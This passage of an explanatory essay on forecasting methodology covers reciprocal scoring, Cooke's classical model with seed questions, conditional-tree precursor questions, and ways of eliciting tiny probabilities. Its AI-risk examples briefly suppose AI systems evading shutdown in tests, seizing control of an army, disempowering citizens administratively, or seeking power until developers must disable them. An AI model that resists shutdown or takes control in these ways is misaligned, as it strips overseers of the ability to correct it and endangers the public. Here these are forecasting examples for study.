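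Panels can also settle on a low-effort answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths for the next century. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. The low-effort answers are ruled out if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the work, and if everyone who does the work expects the others to reach the same answer. The second condition is doubtful for AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, both sides worked for weeks and their estimates still differed by more than a factor of 100.

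Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. The participants answered ten questions about 30 June, on subjects such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers randomly offered each participant one of three kinds of prize. Separately, 17 superforecasters answered the same questions. The table gives each group's median accuracy in standard deviations above the lottery group's average, so higher is better.

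| Group | Prizes for | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 433 participants | Nothing (a lottery) | 0.34 |
| 428 participants | Matching the superforecasters | 0.52 |
| 423 participants | Matching the outcome | 0.53 |
| 17 superforecasters | Matching the outcome | 0.87 |

The group predicting the superforecasters was as accurate as the group predicting the outcome, and both were significantly more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used all five percentiles each participant gave for a question, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse (p = 0.03). But that measure adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome, so people can score better by giving nearly the same number five times. The group predicting the outcome typically gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions, which may explain why it scored better.

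Forecasting in the experiment was easier than forecasting extinction in one important way, because participants had a link to past data for every question. Those data were a good guide both to the outcome and to what superforecasters would predict. For extinction, by contrast, a participant could predict a panel's answer just by knowing its members' opinions.

### How two panels can agree and both be wrong

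Suppose the true probability of a disaster is 8%, but a well-known study mistakenly puts it at 2%. Everyone on two panels of forecasters has read the study. The members of one panel answer 1%, 2% and 3%, and the members of the other answer 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%. Both medians are 2%, so the panels agree, but both are wrong by a factor of four. Adding more forecasters would average out their individual errors but not the error they share.

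Now Mira, who is on the first panel, finds the mistake and concludes that the probability is 8%. If she cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best answer is

(8% + 9 × 2%) / 10 = 2.6%

Karger and colleagues reply that in a large panel, somebody else would probably find the mistake too. If each of 50 people on the other panel has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5% (0.9 to the 50th power). But one person's discovery doesn't change the panel's median, so Mira should report 8% only if she expects whoever finds the mistake to convince about half of the panel.

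### Ranking 13 COVID-19 policies

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody could score against actual outcomes. Two teams, with 22 accurate forecasters between them, spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how many would die if the government immediately introduced any one of 11 measures or either of two bundles of measures.

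The researchers specified "immediately" because governments are more likely to require masks when an epidemic is severe. A forecaster who thinks masks save lives might therefore predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. Assuming the policy starts at once removes this problem.

| Policy | Deaths prevented in 2020 (median) |
|---|---|
| Short-term bundle: stay-at-home order, mask mandate and free masks | 48,000 |
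| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 people | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 |
| Long-term bundle: closed schools, contact tracing and vaccine prize | 20,000 |
| Free masks for everyone | 16,500 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 |
| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 |
| Closing universities | 10,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
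| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 people | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The order at the bottom is uncertain, because another table in the paper implies that the vaccine prize would prevent 15,000 deaths and places the ban on larger gatherings last. The medians in the two tables were apparently calculated differently.

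The forecasters were much too optimistic about the epidemic itself. Their combined median for 2020 was about 285,000 deaths, and the official count was almost 379,000 (higher than the COVID Tracking Project's total). Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September, which was above their 95th percentile. Most of these policies could have saved more lives in a worse epidemic, so the estimated effects are probably too small, but the ranking could still be right.

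Later research partly supports the ranking. A study of 114 European regions also found that limits on large gatherings did relatively little. But several studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, though the forecasters considered them the best single measure. Karger and colleagues point out that the order they described was stricter than most American ones.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, and that the two differed by about 15% on average. The most common reason was that their own team's median seemed a good predictor of the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Mira would reason the same way. Reciprocal scoring tests agreement and encourages effort, but it leads to accurate forecasts only if the panels share no large error.

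Comparing people's answers with other forecasts may be more useful for finding talented forecasters. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an essay by a member of the original Good Judgment Project, it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones. The comparison could be much quicker, and organisers could later check against real outcomes whether they had picked the right people.

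### Cooke's classical model

In the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, experts answer "seed" questions from their field before they estimate the unknown quantity. The organisers already know the answers to the seed questions or will soon learn them, so they can check the experts' accuracy on those questions, though not on the unknown quantity itself. Analysts have used the model for nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on the island of Montserrat. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness. Inspectors had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for *Salmonella* in 2016 and found 200 positive, and 48 experts estimated the number of positives.

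For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, the true values will fall into these intervals about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the actual shares s₁ to s₄. With N seed questions, the mismatch is

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. For large N, it can be calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

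The information score rewards narrow ranges. If rᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that the expert's interval i covers, the score for one question is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

and analysts average it over all questions. The two scores combine into an overall score, from which each expert's weight follows, as Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain. In the usual version, analysts multiply the two scores and can give no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a chosen minimum.

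In an invented example, Vera and Paul answer 20 seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Vera always gives 30, 50 and 70 as her percentiles, and Paul always gives 45, 50 and 55.

| | Vera | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each of the four intervals | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.456 | 0.011 |
| Weight | 98% | 2% |

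Paul's answers are more than three times as informative as Vera's, but eight of the 20 true values fall outside his ranges, which should miss only two. The calibration score can vary by a factor of hundreds, while the information score usually varies much less, so overconfident experts have little influence.

### How well performance weights work

Cooke and colleagues reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts were so badly calibrated that a statistical test would reject their probabilities at the 5% level. To test weighting experts by performance, the researchers calculated the weights from about 80% of a study's seed questions, scored the weighted pool on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. The weighted pool had a better combined score than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies.

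The weighted pool did better overall because its ranges were narrower, although its average calibration score was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. That trade-off may suit an engineer who needs a precise estimate, but not a government mainly worried about missing an extreme outcome.

Asking experts for ranges helps even if every expert gets equal weight. On the beef question, the average of the 48 experts' medians was 533, but the median of their equally weighted pool was close to 200. Across all studies, averaging the medians typically produced an error 1.46 times as large as using the equally weighted pool and 1.65 times as large as using the performance-weighted pool. The 1.65 figure is less reliable because Cooke and colleagues seem to have calculated the weights from the same questions they used to measure the errors.

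The differences between experts were also too large to be luck. The researchers shuffled the answers in each study 1,000 times to create panels of imaginary experts. If the real experts differed only by chance, the real panel's average calibration score should have been higher than those of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but this happened in 20. The American disease modellers, whose accuracy varied too much from week to week for weighting to help, may resemble the minority of panels in which weighting makes little difference.

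### Seed questions for an unprecedented technology

Colson and Cooke note in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that researchers can rarely check whether experts who do well on the seed questions also do well on the real question, so they hold back some of the seeds and test on those instead. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results might not carry over if an expert's performance depended on the particular seeds or on the circumstances of the interview.

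One suggested way to find seeds is to treat the real question as an experiment that is possible in principle but not in practice, and then look for similar experiments whose results are unpublished. For the risk of an engineered pandemic, an organiser could ask how many beginners completed a laboratory task with help from AI in a trial whose results are still secret. For AI takeover, the seeds could come from unpublished tests of how often AI systems try to avoid being shut down. For nuclear war, they could be the number of false alarms recorded in documents that a government is about to declassify.

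Seed questions would show which experts understand laboratory work, AI behaviour or warning systems. But whether AI causes extinction also depends on how companies and governments react and whether defences work, and it is hard to think of seed questions about a global struggle with a superhuman machine. An expert whose 90% ranges are accurate may still be unable to tell a 0.4% risk from a 3% risk.

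In the 2022 tournament, accuracy was almost unrelated to estimates of risk for 2100, so weighting participants by accuracy should on average leave the mean estimate about the same. A particular set of seed questions could still change the mean a lot. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every choice of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100%. In a study of AI risk, replacing three seed questions could therefore change an estimate from 20% to 0.1%. Using the classical model also requires assuming that experts' accuracy on the seed questions applies to questions about extinction.

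### Finding events that would change a forecast

Precursor questions work like the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration. A good one concerns an earlier event that might really happen and that would change the long-range forecast considerably. Suppose Ines gives extinction by AI a probability u of 2%. She gives an earlier event a probability c, and would move to u₁ if it happened and to u₀ if it did not. One way to measure the value of the question is her expected squared change of mind:

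V = c(u₁ − u)² + (1 − c)(u₀ − u)²

Learning for certain whether extinction will happen would be worth u(1 − u), or 0.0196. Dividing V by that number gives the share of her uncertainty that answering the question would remove.

| Event by 2030 | Probability | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI evades shutdown in a test | 10% | 11% | 1% | 4.6% |
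| An AI seizes control of an army | 0.1% | 50% | 1.95% | 1.2% |
| AI revenue doubles again | 60% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The army question would change her mind most if the event happened, but she hardly expects it to, so the question removes less uncertainty than the shutdown question. She considers yes and no nearly equally likely on the revenue question, but neither answer would change her mind much.

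As with any crux, Ines's two possible forecasts, weighted by the probability of each test result, must average to her original 2%. If she had said that a reassuring result in the shutdown test would leave her at 2%, her answers would imply an overall forecast of 2.9%, and she would have to revise at least one of them. Precursor questions can therefore reveal incoherence long before anyone knows the outcome.

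In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this idea to find better questions about AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each gave a probability that AI would cause extinction before 2100, then named events, usually at three successive dates, that would change it. Each chain of events formed a "conditional tree". The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of extinction.

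The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

| Question | Average uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response, by 2050 | 6.34% |
| "Administrative disempowerment" by AI, by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers having to disable a power-seeking AI, by 2050 | 1.59% |
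| Feasibility of pathogens that could cause extinction, by 2030 | 1.37% |
| Best question from the platforms | 0.28% |

"Administrative disempowerment" would include AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Nine of the 13 interview questions removed more uncertainty than any platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

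The platform questions were a weak benchmark, because McCaslin and colleagues chose them for their popularity, and forecasters often like questions for reasons unrelated to extinction. Only eight people gave ratings, and they made some of them in a minute or less. Even the best question left about 94% of the uncertainty unresolved. That question is also about whether AI has already killed many people, so it would give warning very late.

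The forecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts were more interested in what AI could do and whether developers had succeeded in giving it the intended goals. The forecasters were mostly sceptical about AI risk and the experts mostly worried, so the study can't show whether this difference came from their training or their opinions. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an essay on the website LessWrong, adds that people often disagree because they see the world differently. If so, an event that would settle the matter for one person may barely change another's mind.

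The method also assumes that people will update their forecasts as they said they would. Ines may promise to move to 11% after a worrying test, but then decide that the test was badly designed. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this when the first questions resolve in 2030. Since August 2024, Metaculus has let anyone forecast extinction by AI, four of the most informative events, and extinction conditional on each event. The results will show which events happened and whether people updated as promised. But a forecaster can be coherent and update as promised even if her initial forecast is ten times too high.

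### Asking for very small probabilities

People usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible but overestimate its probability once someone asks them to think about it, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a Forecasting Research Institute post about plans to follow up the 2022 tournament. Asking people about extinction may therefore raise the probability they assign to it, which is what the researcher wants to measure.

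Part of the problem is the percentage scale. Someone who thinks the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 but can only give whole percentages must choose between 0%, which means impossible, and 1%, which is a hundred times too high. If everyone in a group believes the chance is 0.01%, but one in ten rounds up to 1% and the rest report 0.01%, the average is 0.109%, about eleven times what they all believe. The median is still 0.01%, but it would rise to 1% if more than half rounded up.

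Researchers can ask for odds, such as "1 in 10,000", or use comparisons with events of known probability. An interviewer might ask whether extinction by AI is more or less likely than getting ten heads in a row with a fair coin (1 in 1,024). If the respondent says "less likely", she asks about twenty heads in a row (about 1 in a million). If the respondent thinks extinction is more likely than that, she tries fifteen heads (1 in 32,768), and continues until the respondent can't choose between the two.

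The response format can greatly change people's estimates. When researchers asked the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, estimates fell by a factor of a million, enough to turn 2% into 1 in 50 million.

A lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, because people who have no idea may choose something near the middle of whatever scale they see. The middle is 50% on a percentage scale, but 1 in 100,000 on a scale of odds that runs from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion in steps of a factor of ten. A list of comparisons can also influence answers, since one full of lottery wins and meteorite strikes suggests that the answer should be tiny. The percentage scale may therefore produce estimates that are much too high, and the odds scale may produce estimates that are much too low.

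Asking the same person in both formats tests coherence. If she answers 1% in one and 1 in 10 million in the other, at least one answer doesn't express her belief, and the interviewer can show her both and ask her to reconsider. To find out which format is more accurate, researchers could try both on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. The result may not apply to human extinction, because people may judge lightning risk accurately from cases they have heard of, and human extinction has no past cases.
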